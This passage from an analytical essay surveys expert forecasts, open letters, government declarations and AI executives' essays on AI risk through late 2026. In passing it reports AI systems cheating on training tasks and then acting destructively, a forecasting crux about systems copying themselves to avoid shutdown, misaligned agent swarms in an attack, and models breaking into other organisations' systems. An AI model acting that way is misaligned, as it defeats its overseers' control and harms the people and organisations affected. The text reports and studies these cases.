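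In a Delphi study, experts influence one another without a debate. They answer a set of questions, see how the group answered, and answer again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes three such rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks from AI more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if society carried on as usual, and five if it took practical precautions. Those five included dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power.

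That study set a low threshold for a catastrophe, either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, so these figures should not be compared with estimates of extinction. The fall from 18 risks to five is more relevant here because it means the experts considered much of the danger preventable. Someone who believes that can give an alarming forecast for a careless world and still be a conditional optimist.

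### A debate between worried and sceptical forecasters

The most thorough attempt to make the two sides agree took place in April and May 2023. It followed a forecasting tournament by Karger and colleagues, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. For the new study, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for people whose views were even further apart.

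For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

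Besides the risk itself, Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would become powerful, meaning that it would outperform people at almost every relevant task, and what might go wrong over a much longer period. The median answers were:

| | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| **Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start** | 25% | 0.1% |
| **The same, at the end** | 20% | 0.12% |
| **Powerful AI by 2100** | 88% | 90% |
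| **At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years** | 40% | 30% |
| **Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future** | 2045 | 2450 |

After two months, the worried group still thought catastrophe was more than 150 times as likely as the sceptics did. The gap had narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the worried group had lowered its estimate. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard.

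Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle to agreement. The sceptics also spent about two working weeks on the arguments and hardly changed their views. This counts against the hope that learning the arguments would make sceptics worried, which Field's correlation might seem to support. However, there were only 11 sceptics, and most were not AI researchers. Gates's interviewees, who were AI researchers, may have been easier to persuade because many had never considered the arguments before.

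Rosenberg and colleagues also asked both groups to look for "cruxes", events observable by 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that a leading system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points. A useful crux has to be uncertain, and both groups have to accept in advance that the answer would change their minds. Few of the proposed events met both conditions.

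Most of the disagreement concerned the more distant future. The groups differed on how soon AI would far exceed people in every field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to danger. None of these questions can be clearly tested before 2030. The sceptics also gave more weight to how rarely the world changes that drastically, while the worried group relied more on arguments about what a very capable machine would do.

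Despite their 0.12% estimate, the sceptics were also concerned about AI's long-term risks. They were as confident as the worried group that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, and they gave a 30% chance to a very bad outcome within 1,000 years, meaning extinction or a large fall in population or well-being. But they expected slower change, with people remaining the main force in the world for four centuries longer than the worried group expected, which would leave far more time to notice and correct mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a similar distinction between capability and power.

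A researcher's worry about this century may therefore depend more on how quickly she expects AI's capability to turn into power than on whether she thinks AI could ever go badly wrong. That expectation also affects her hopes, because someone who expects the process to take 400 years should not expect AI to end disease in the next 20.

The institute has since begun to collect forecasts on a larger scale. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys in which computer scientists, economists and other experts make numerical predictions about AI, which the institute can later compare with events. Portfolio reports that the median expert thinks generative AI will assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, and expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

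By 2030 the institute will know which of them was closer on questions like that one. The record may help in judging forecasts of growth and employment, and would be a reason to trust some people more than others. It may do less to settle the argument about catastrophe, because in the 2023 debate the participants' expectations for the period up to 2030 explained very little of their disagreement about 2100.

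## Open letters, charters and government declarations

A survey records each researcher's own answer, but an open letter needs wording that other people will also sign. Seven well-known texts from 2015 to 2026 differ in how they present AI's benefits alongside its dangers. Some concede that the benefits are real and then turn to the danger. Some say people will get the benefits only if they handle the danger, and others leave the benefits out.

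| Text | Who stands behind it | Request or pledge | What comes first | How benefit and danger are linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Research priorities letter, January 2015** | Academics, company researchers and safety researchers | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | Benefit | Condition |
| **OpenAI Charter, 2018** | One company | Safe AGI that benefits everyone, and help for a safer rival that is close to success | Benefit | Condition |
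| **Pause letter, March 2023** | Academics and the public, with few heads of AI companies | Six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Danger | Condition, with the benefits at the end |
| **Extinction statement, May 2023** | Academics and the heads of three leading AI companies | A global priority, with no particular measure | Danger | Benefits left out |
| **Bletchley Declaration, November 2023** | 28 countries and the European Union | Joint research and continued talks | Benefit | Condition |
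| **Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025** | Scientists, politicians, religious leaders and celebrities | A prohibition until two conditions hold | Benefit, in the preamble only | Concession in the preamble, benefits left out of the statement |
| **"Pacing the Frontier", July 2026** | Employees of AI companies | Tools for slowing AI development if necessary | Benefit | Concession, then condition |

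### Benefits first, in 2015 and 2018

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI in January 2015. It then published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signers call the potential benefits of AI "huge" and suggest that it might help to end disease and poverty. They mention danger only as "potential pitfalls" and do not name one. They ask for research on making AI systems do what people want, and give AI's great potential as the reason.

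More than 70 researchers had signed the open letter by 11 January, according to a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk (*Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, 2015). The version in *AI Magazine* appeared under ten names, including those of all three founders of DeepMind (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015). Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Yann LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now disagree sharply about AI risk. Katja Grace signed too, years before she led the AI Impacts surveys whose wording Dietterich criticised.

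The mild wording had practical results. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported that month that Elon Musk, another signer, had announced $10 million for the kind of research the letter described. But a reader new to the field would hardly have guessed from the letter that some of its signers feared human extinction.

A company writing alone has fewer people to please and can make firmer promises. In its Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The first principle is about sharing those benefits, and the second is about safety. OpenAI says it worries about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", but doesn't name any catastrophe.

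In its Charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, because advocating safety alone would not be enough. Carlsmith gave a similar reason for joining Anthropic. Under both arguments, a company has to take part in the race it is worried about.

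The promise was unusually concrete for such a text, though OpenAI would have judged for itself whether a rival's values were good enough. A company can also rewrite a document that it wrote alone. In its filings for 2016 and 2017, OpenAI described its goal as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to Fortune (2026). It has since become a business with investors. The website index.vn reported that OpenAI omitted the pledge to stop competing from a new set of principles in 2026. OpenAI still presents itself as both optimistic about AI and "clear-eyed about the risks", but this commits it to much less than the pledge did.

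### The pause letter and the one-sentence statement

The Future of Life Institute's second letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), reversed the order of its first by putting risks before benefits. It begins with "profound risks to society and humanity" and describes AI companies as caught in an "out-of-control race". It asks whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take over satisfying jobs, outnumber and replace humans, and put control of civilisation at risk. As evidence it cites both Bostrom's book on superintelligence and Timnit Gebru's paper on language models.

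The signers wanted all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that others could verify. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do this quickly. The laboratories and outside experts would use the time to agree on safety rules. The signers discuss the benefits only in the final paragraph, where they write that "humanity can enjoy a flourishing future with AI" and propose a "long AI summer" in which society enjoys what it already has and adapts.

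The letter drew 31,810 signatures. Bengio, Russell and Musk signed, but the overview *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that it had little support from the leaders of AI companies. Hinton refused to sign because he thought the request was unrealistic. Someone could share every fear in the letter and still think that six months was too short or that GPT-4 was the wrong threshold. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research, and that its explanations did not necessarily reflect the signers' views.

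Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Its preamble is more than twice as long, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted, and explains that people find it difficult to voice such concerns. The centre wanted to publicise how many experts shared them.

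More than 350 people had signed the AI extinction statement when Roose (2023) reported on it in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Microsoft executives also signed, but according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Meta's leaders had not.

Sam Altman and Hinton could both sign because the sentence requires so little agreement. A signer does not have to think extinction is likely or close, or say whether it would come from misuse or loss of control. Someone who wanted to ban AGI could sign, as could someone who wanted to build it next year. The hopeful but worried researcher from the first section could sign without changing any of her estimates.

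Almost every claim added to an open letter reduces the number of people willing to sign it. Suppose that each claim in a letter is acceptable to 80 of 100 researchers, independently of the others. Then 80 will sign a letter that makes one claim, but only about 33 will sign one that makes five. Real opinions are correlated, so the loss would usually be smaller, but the pause letter required agreement on the danger, the length of the pause, the systems it covered and the role of governments.

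Being short helped the statement gain signers but made it less useful as a guide to action. Governments deal with nuclear weapons through treaties and inspections, and with pandemics through vaccines and disease monitoring, so even the comparison with these risks leaves open what they should do about AI. Two signers could disagree on every proposed law. Nor can anyone check whether the world has made something a priority, as they could check whether companies had paused for six months.

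In July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, organised a letter from other technologists that emphasised AI's benefits and played down the danger. Rashik Parmar, then head of BCS, told Fortune (2023) that the signers expected AI to be a "trusted co-pilot" in work and healthcare and did not believe in "evil robot overlords". For this to happen, he said, licensed professionals would have to build AI to international standards. Both sides therefore agreed that good results require some care, but disagreed about what would happen without it.

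### Prohibiting superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched its most far-reaching request, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signers included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, and ranged politically from Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon to Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The institute now lists more than 134,000 signatures.

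A paragraph of context above the statement says that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity". The next sentence begins with "However" and turns to companies that want to build superintelligence, and to dangers that include unemployment, loss of freedom and extinction. The text therefore links the benefits to AI tools and the dangers to superintelligence. Jones thought the same advances would bring both the greatest prosperity and the greatest danger. If he is right, people cannot separate the two so neatly.

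How much people would lose under a prohibition depends largely on whether these benefits require superintelligence. If ordinary AI tools can find cures for most diseases, people would give up little by waiting. But if only superintelligence can stop ageing, as Bostrom's calculation supposes, many people alive now would lose decades or centuries of life. The statement assumes that ordinary tools are enough, without arguing for it.

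The signers disagree about whether superintelligence is worth having. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Bengio on what people must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls such machines "completely unnecessary". Russell says the proposal is not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. All three can accept the text because it sets conditions for ending the prohibition without saying whether it should ever end.

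The first condition could make it last a very long time. Worried and sceptical forecasters still disagreed after two months of debate, so a broad consensus that superintelligence is safe may be hard to reach even if it is.

### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026 more than a thousand people who work at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It begins with the hope that AI "could help create a dramatically better future", but says this is not guaranteed. The signers say that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. This is a cautious version of Good's intelligence explosion. They add that society may need the option to slow AI development in order to realise its potential, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

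The signers ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported this correctly for Fortune. For CNN, Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, wrote that the signers had urged the government to slow development. The difference between developing these tools and using them is central to the text, and some readers missed it on the first day.

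Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the statement, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also welcomed it as companies. Their support required little of them at the time, since OpenAI spoke of a need to slow down only "at some point in the future".

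The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thought the letter's writers had said about as much as they could without losing important signers. He listed three choices that helped: asking for preparation rather than action, avoiding words such as "pause", and not spelling out the threat to humanity's existence.

Nate Soares, whom Mowshowitz quotes, did not think the trade-off was worth it. He objected that "not guaranteed" is a strange way to describe a technology that experts give anything from a 2% to a more than 90% chance of destroying civilisation. He wrote that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed like that about it. He also objected to the phrase "to realize AI's potential", because AI has the potential to kill everyone too, and the phrase implies that AI's potential is a good thing that only needs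 some extra care.

Soares is right about the wording, and even Mowshowitz would have preferred "potential upside". But "AI's potential" also meant its benefits in 2015, and the phrase reassures people who might otherwise mistake a warning for hostility to technology. The statement also includes the phrase "emerging risks", which might mean hacking to a senator and the end of humanity to a signer. Mowshowitz thinks this ambiguity was deliberate and justified. The ambiguity did bring in signers, but it also lets officials deal with hacking and say they have done what the signers wanted.

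Earlier that month, Erik Brynjolfsson and other economists had published "We Must Act Now", which soon had nearly 2,000 signers. "We Must Act Now" avoided the problem by mentioning risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as major gains in living standards in the same sentence, without making either depend on the other (quoted in Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026). Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen, who usually disagree about economic policy, both signed.

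### What a signature can show

The comments under "Pacing the Frontier" are the best evidence of how much private disagreement one text can cover. A copy of the list from launch day, which a GitHub user saved as akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signers, of whom 70 explained their reasons:

- Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in a "deadly race", and that people must coordinate to slow it down if they are to survive.
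- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet, but wants the option to slow down.
- Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that slowing AI on purpose could do more harm than good. He signed so that any attempt would at least be well planned.
- Dylan Moore of OpenAI supports the goal but wants the United States to keep its lead.

A reader who had only the statement might attribute the same moderate worry to all four. The statement covers only what the signers agree on, so readers can't infer each signer's full views from it. Commenting was optional, and the 70 who did may be more worried or more doubtful than the rest.

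People also sign for reasons other than agreement with every word. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said he signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Employees may also follow their chief executive's lead in signing or not signing. Nearly a quarter of the signers on the launch-day list withheld their names, so some presumably saw a risk in being identified.

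A missing signature is even harder to interpret. Mowshowitz reproduces rough estimates, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of the launch, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind. The other 90% at Anthropic may have disagreed, or may have been too busy to read it that day.

Bengio's signatures show the danger of inferring a signatory's hope or despair from a text. He signed the pause letter on 29 March 2023, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, and so put his name to a "flourishing future with AI". In May he signed the extinction statement, which does not mention benefits, but he had not lost his hopes in those two months.

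Changes in wording are evidence of what prominent people are willing to say in public. In 2015 Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed a letter about "pitfalls", and in 2023 he signed a sentence about extinction. Yet the median respondent to AI Impacts' surveys thought an extremely bad outcome no more likely in 2023 than in 2016. Those surveys reached different people from the ones who sign letters, but their results suggest that much of the change was in how openly researchers spoke about a danger that many of them already took seriously.

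### From Bletchley to the White House

Governments avoided the word "extinction" even when they came closest to the scientists' fears. In November 2023 Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and says that people must design and use AI safely to realise them. The British government's summary, on the page *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), also treats safety as a condition, promising to unlock AI's benefits "by ensuring it remains safe".

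The Bletchley Declaration spends two paragraphs on the opportunities of AI before turning to its dangers in the third. The governments begin with bias, privacy and deceptive content. They then warn that the most capable systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", on purpose or by accident, and name both misuse and problems of control. Diplomats worried about discrimination and those worried about bioweapons could each find a paragraph that addressed their concern, and poorer countries could point to a passage about closing the digital divide.

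The declaration was so broad that it could bind its signers to little. They promised to study the risks together, develop policies suited to each country and meet again, and they used "where appropriate" or "as appropriate" five times. Still, the United States and China both accepted in the document that AI could cause a catastrophe, which was a considerable achievement.

Later summits gave safety less prominence, as their names suggest. South Korea's smaller meeting in Seoul in May 2024 gave innovation and inclusion equal standing with safety. France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said there that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. India called its February 2026 meeting in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit and organised it around people, planet and progress. One of its seven working groups covered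 safe and trusted AI.

The United States and Britain both declined to sign the statement adopted in Paris, for different reasons. Vance warned against excessive regulation. The British government said that the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. At least one of the two governments was therefore still worried about AI, even though neither signed. The American position had also changed with the election of a new president, though the officials who signed at Bletchley may still have held their earlier views.

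In September 2026 an official text again covered AI's dangers, though more narrowly. Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". He also vowed never to "stifle" AI.

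An outside auditor might find a fault a company missed or preferred to ignore, so the accord could do some good even without legal force. But the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" had asked for an international way to slow everyone down together, and controls within six American companies would not provide one. A company has good reasons to accept an invitation from a president who can regulate it, whatever its leaders think about superintelligence. Meta's presence therefore does not show that its leaders now agree with the extinction statement they did not sign in 2023.

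## Essays by leaders of AI companies, and the charge of self-interest

A chief executive can sign a joint text such as the White House accord without explaining why he keeps building what he warns about. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have tried to explain this in essays. Altman wrote two blog posts on machine intelligence in 2015 and returned to the subject in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) and *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). Amodei wrote about the benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, then called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). The speech on optimism and fear by Amodei's co-founder Jack Clark belongs with these essays.

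| Text | Benefits | Dangers | Link between them | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Altman, early 2015** | Few | Extinction, perhaps through a machine's indifference | Much depends on who builds the first such machine | Government regulation and money for safety research |
| **Altman, February 2023** | Abundance, faster growth, new science | Misuse, accidents, social disruption | The benefits are too great to give up for ever | Gradual release, and later outside review |
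| **Amodei, October 2024** | Decades of medical progress within a few years, less poverty | Mentioned but set aside | The risks stand between people and the benefits | Democracies should lead and share the gains |
| **Altman, June 2025** | Cheap intelligence and rapid discovery | Misalignment, lost jobs, concentrated power | Condition | Solve alignment, then spread access widely |
| **Clark, October 2025** | Very capable systems, with few details | Systems with unintended goals that design their successors | People can tame AI only if they admit what it is | Listen to the public and publish data |
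| **Amodei, January 2026** | As in 2024, in brief | Rogue AI, mass destruction, seizure of power, lost jobs, unforeseen effects | The same capability brings both | Transparency laws and limits on chip exports |
| **Amodei, September 2026** | Cures for most major diseases in 5 to 10 years | Loss of control, misuse, economic disruption | Slower progress would let safety catch up | Outside evaluators inside companies, then national and global coordination |

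### How the explanations changed

When Altman wrote his first posts, he ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, and OpenAI did not yet exist. He called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He wrote that regulation would ideally slow down the bad actors and speed up the good ones. That May he applied the idea to Google in an email to Elon Musk, which later came out in a lawsuit. He wrote that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He and Musk founded OpenAI with several others in December.

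By 2023 Altman was putting the benefits first, though he still wrote that OpenAI would act as if the risks were existential. He added that at some point it might be important for outsiders to review new systems before companies trained them. A month later the pause letter quoted this sentence and said that point had come, but OpenAI did not pause.

*The Gentle Singularity* is the calmest of Altman's essays. He describes alignment as a problem to solve on the way to cheap superintelligence for everyone, and he does not mention extinction. The calm tone could reflect the interests of a company with products to sell, or the experience of watching AI become useful for ten years without a catastrophe. The essays alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

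Altman sounded worried again on 30 November 2026, when he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published "People must remain in control of the future". They want limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, because even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, but they also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) suggested sarcastically that Altman himself could do something about the pace of AI progress.

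Amodei's hopes for AI are partly personal. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* to give people something inspiring to fight for. In it he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works alone for days or weeks. In 2024 he asked what such a country could do for medicine, and in January 2026 he used the same definition to ask what a national security adviser should think if 50 million such geniuses appeared in 2027.

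Amodei thinks Hinton's kind of argument, that almost any goal leads a machine to seek power, is too neat to prove that disaster is likely. Models learn from human writing and take on something like personalities, so they do not pursue one goal single-mindedly, but this also makes them unpredictable. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat and then trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, concluded that it must be a bad person, and began to behave destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem by telling the model that cheating was welcome during that training. Amodei takes such cases as evidence that developers can fix the failures they know about, and that there are probably many they don't. He thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively.

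In the same essay he called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". Eight months later he wrote that companies must slow down. He gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The second was that he had learned from the attack on Hugging Face how a swarm of misaligned agents behaves, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

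Amodei also explained why he had seen little point in a pause in 2023. He said the models of the time could not deceive or plan well enough to be worth studying for those dangers, and compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This reasonably explains why he changed his mind, but not how the obstacle he had described in January, that authoritarian states would carry on, had become easier to overcome. He relies on America's lead over China and on export controls to protect that lead.

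Clark told his audience that AI is "a real and mysterious creature", and that some people spend a lot of money to persuade the public it is only a tool. He wanted people worried about jobs, children's safety or misaligned systems to force companies like his to publish what they know about each. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a standards body in July 2026, and in September he supported Amodei's plan.

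### The argument for careful people leading

Altman's email and Amodei's essays depend on much the same argument, which has four premises:

1. Someone will soon build powerful AI, whatever any one company does.
2. The danger depends on how its developers build it.
3. A careful company among the leaders can build safer systems and get its rivals to copy its methods.
4. These gains outweigh the harm that the company does by speeding up the race.

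If all four are true, a person who fears AI has a good reason to build it.

Anthropic's early history supports the first premise. By its own account, the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. But a company that cannot stop the race alone might still stop it with others. Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported slowing down after Amodei's September essay. The resistance came from governments. Donald Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China through "regulatory monopolies".

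In November, Amodei (2026) still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. Only the first would no longer apply if every country joined the pause. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). If he would not, his argument depends less on the claim that AI is coming anyway than it seems to.

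On the second premise, Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and in September he wrote that an extra year or two would greatly reduce them. Mowshowitz complains that he asserts this without arguing for it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose judgements Gan used, thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) concludes that slowing down for that long requires a deal with China, because America's lead is far too short. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. If Lifland is right, a careful leader would lose its lead long before it finished the safety work.

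Amodei calls the third premise a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI also matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. But according to Mowshowitz, neither company has fully kept this promise, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. Amodei admits that a company can also set an example from second place, though less effectively, which weakens the case for trying to lead. In January he also conceded that the worst companies can endanger everyone even if the best ones behave well.

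The fourth premise is the weakest. Altman helped found OpenAI because he did not want Google to be first. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his co-founders left OpenAI because they felt its leaders did not take the dangers seriously enough, and he described the years since as "almost a side-by-side experiment". Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. Each founder distrusted the existing companies and added another competitor. A founder is also a poor judge of whether his own company is more careful than the others.

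A careful company that joins the race to build superintelligence can lower or raise the risk of catastrophe, depending on how much safer its system is than a rival's. Suppose that without the company, the first superintelligence would carry a 20% risk. The company's entry brings that system forward by a year, and a year of safety research would have cut the risk by a tenth, so a rival's system now carries a 22.2% risk. Suppose also that the company has an even chance of finishing first. If its system is half as dangerous as a rival's, the average risk falls to 16.7%. If its system is only a tenth less dangerous, the average rises to 21.1%. Its system has to be a fifth less dangerous to keep the average at 20%.

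These numbers are invented, and the calculation favors the company because it counts only the first system. If later systems from careless rivals are just as dangerous, finishing first protects people only if the winner can counter them. But the calculation also leaves out the good the company does if rivals copy its methods. Amodei accepts that being ahead "accelerates the field", and he thinks Anthropic's record justifies its strategy. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody can observe how fast the other companies would have moved without Anthropic.

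### Who gains from talk of danger

Critics say these executives warn about AI because the warnings are good for business. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, responded to Clark's speech by accusing Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Yann LeCun had accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of something similar in 2023, and in his essay that year Andreessen compared such executives to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition. The charge has three parts, and the evidence for each is different.

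One part of the charge is that the warnings are advertisements, since someone who says his product may soon outsmart everyone is also saying that it works. Quartz wrote that *The Adolescence of Technology* "also reads as a positioning statement", and Romero reports that some readers took the September essay for a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. In January, Amodei imagined AI and chip companies earning about $3 trillion a year. He meant this as a warning about concentrated wealth, but it could also appeal to prospective shareholders.

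This may explain why warnings do the companies so little harm, but it does not explain the content of the warnings very well. A company that only wanted to impress investors could boast about its models' abilities and leave out the claim that they might kill people. It would have even less reason to name itself as a danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as finding it "somewhat awkward" to write that AI companies are the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. He ranks them there because they control the data centres and could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

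The charge of self-interest has more force when it concerns regulation. Audits and legal staff cost roughly the same for a small developer as for a large one, so rules can protect companies that are already big. In 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable systems, and a licence can keep competitors out. The charge fits less well with the laws Anthropic has helped to pass, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, because, according to Amodei, they exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. It fits better with export controls on chips, which directly weaken Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Amodei argues for the controls on grounds of national security, but they would help his company even if he were wrong about the danger.

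The third part of the charge is that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from harms people suffer now. Alex Reisner, who reported for *The Atlantic* on the NeurIPS research conference in late 2025, found that public conversations about AI were "dominated by imagined" problems. Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating* describes Reisner's account of a talk there by Bengio, who warned that AI might one day deceive its creators or sway public opinion but did not mention that fake videos were already swaying it. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a keynote titled "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?" When a listener objected that everyone already knew about problems such as chatbot addiction, she replied that she kept hearing people discuss "mass unemployment versus human extinction".

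Tufekci and Reisner are right that a conference has limited time, and that spending it on superintelligence leaves less for addiction. Researchers have run experiments to test whether the wider public also cares less about present harms after hearing about extinction. Some harms that were only imagined in 2025 have since occurred. By autumn 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to a list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

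Defenders of the executives reply that the worry is older than the companies. Wiener and Good had no AI products to sell. Altman published his warning ten months before OpenAI existed, and Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, about five years before he helped found Anthropic. It is therefore unlikely that Altman or Amodei invented the worry to sell a product. But a sincere belief can later become useful, and that may affect how often a person mentions it and which remedies he prefers. Despite his early warning, Altman said much less about the worry in 2025.

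Defenders also point out that academics with no shares in these companies have the same fear. Bengio and Russell are the best examples, since Hinton kept his investment in Cohere. Most of the researchers who gave a 5% chance or more to an extremely bad outcome in the AI Impacts survey do not run AI companies either. Their answers show that people can reach this view without a commercial motive, although academics have reputations and grants to think about. This is a good reply to the claim that the fear is only marketing, but it does not answer Reisner and Tufekci, who criticise academics as well and could be right about misplaced attention even if everyone involved were sincere.

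Amodei and his co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. If they do, money is a less convincing explanation of their behaviour, though people also want influence and to be the ones who succeed. A warning made out of self-interest can still be true, so the motives of chief executives matter mainly when people have to take their word for something, such as whether an unreleased system is safe.

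### What the companies did in 2026

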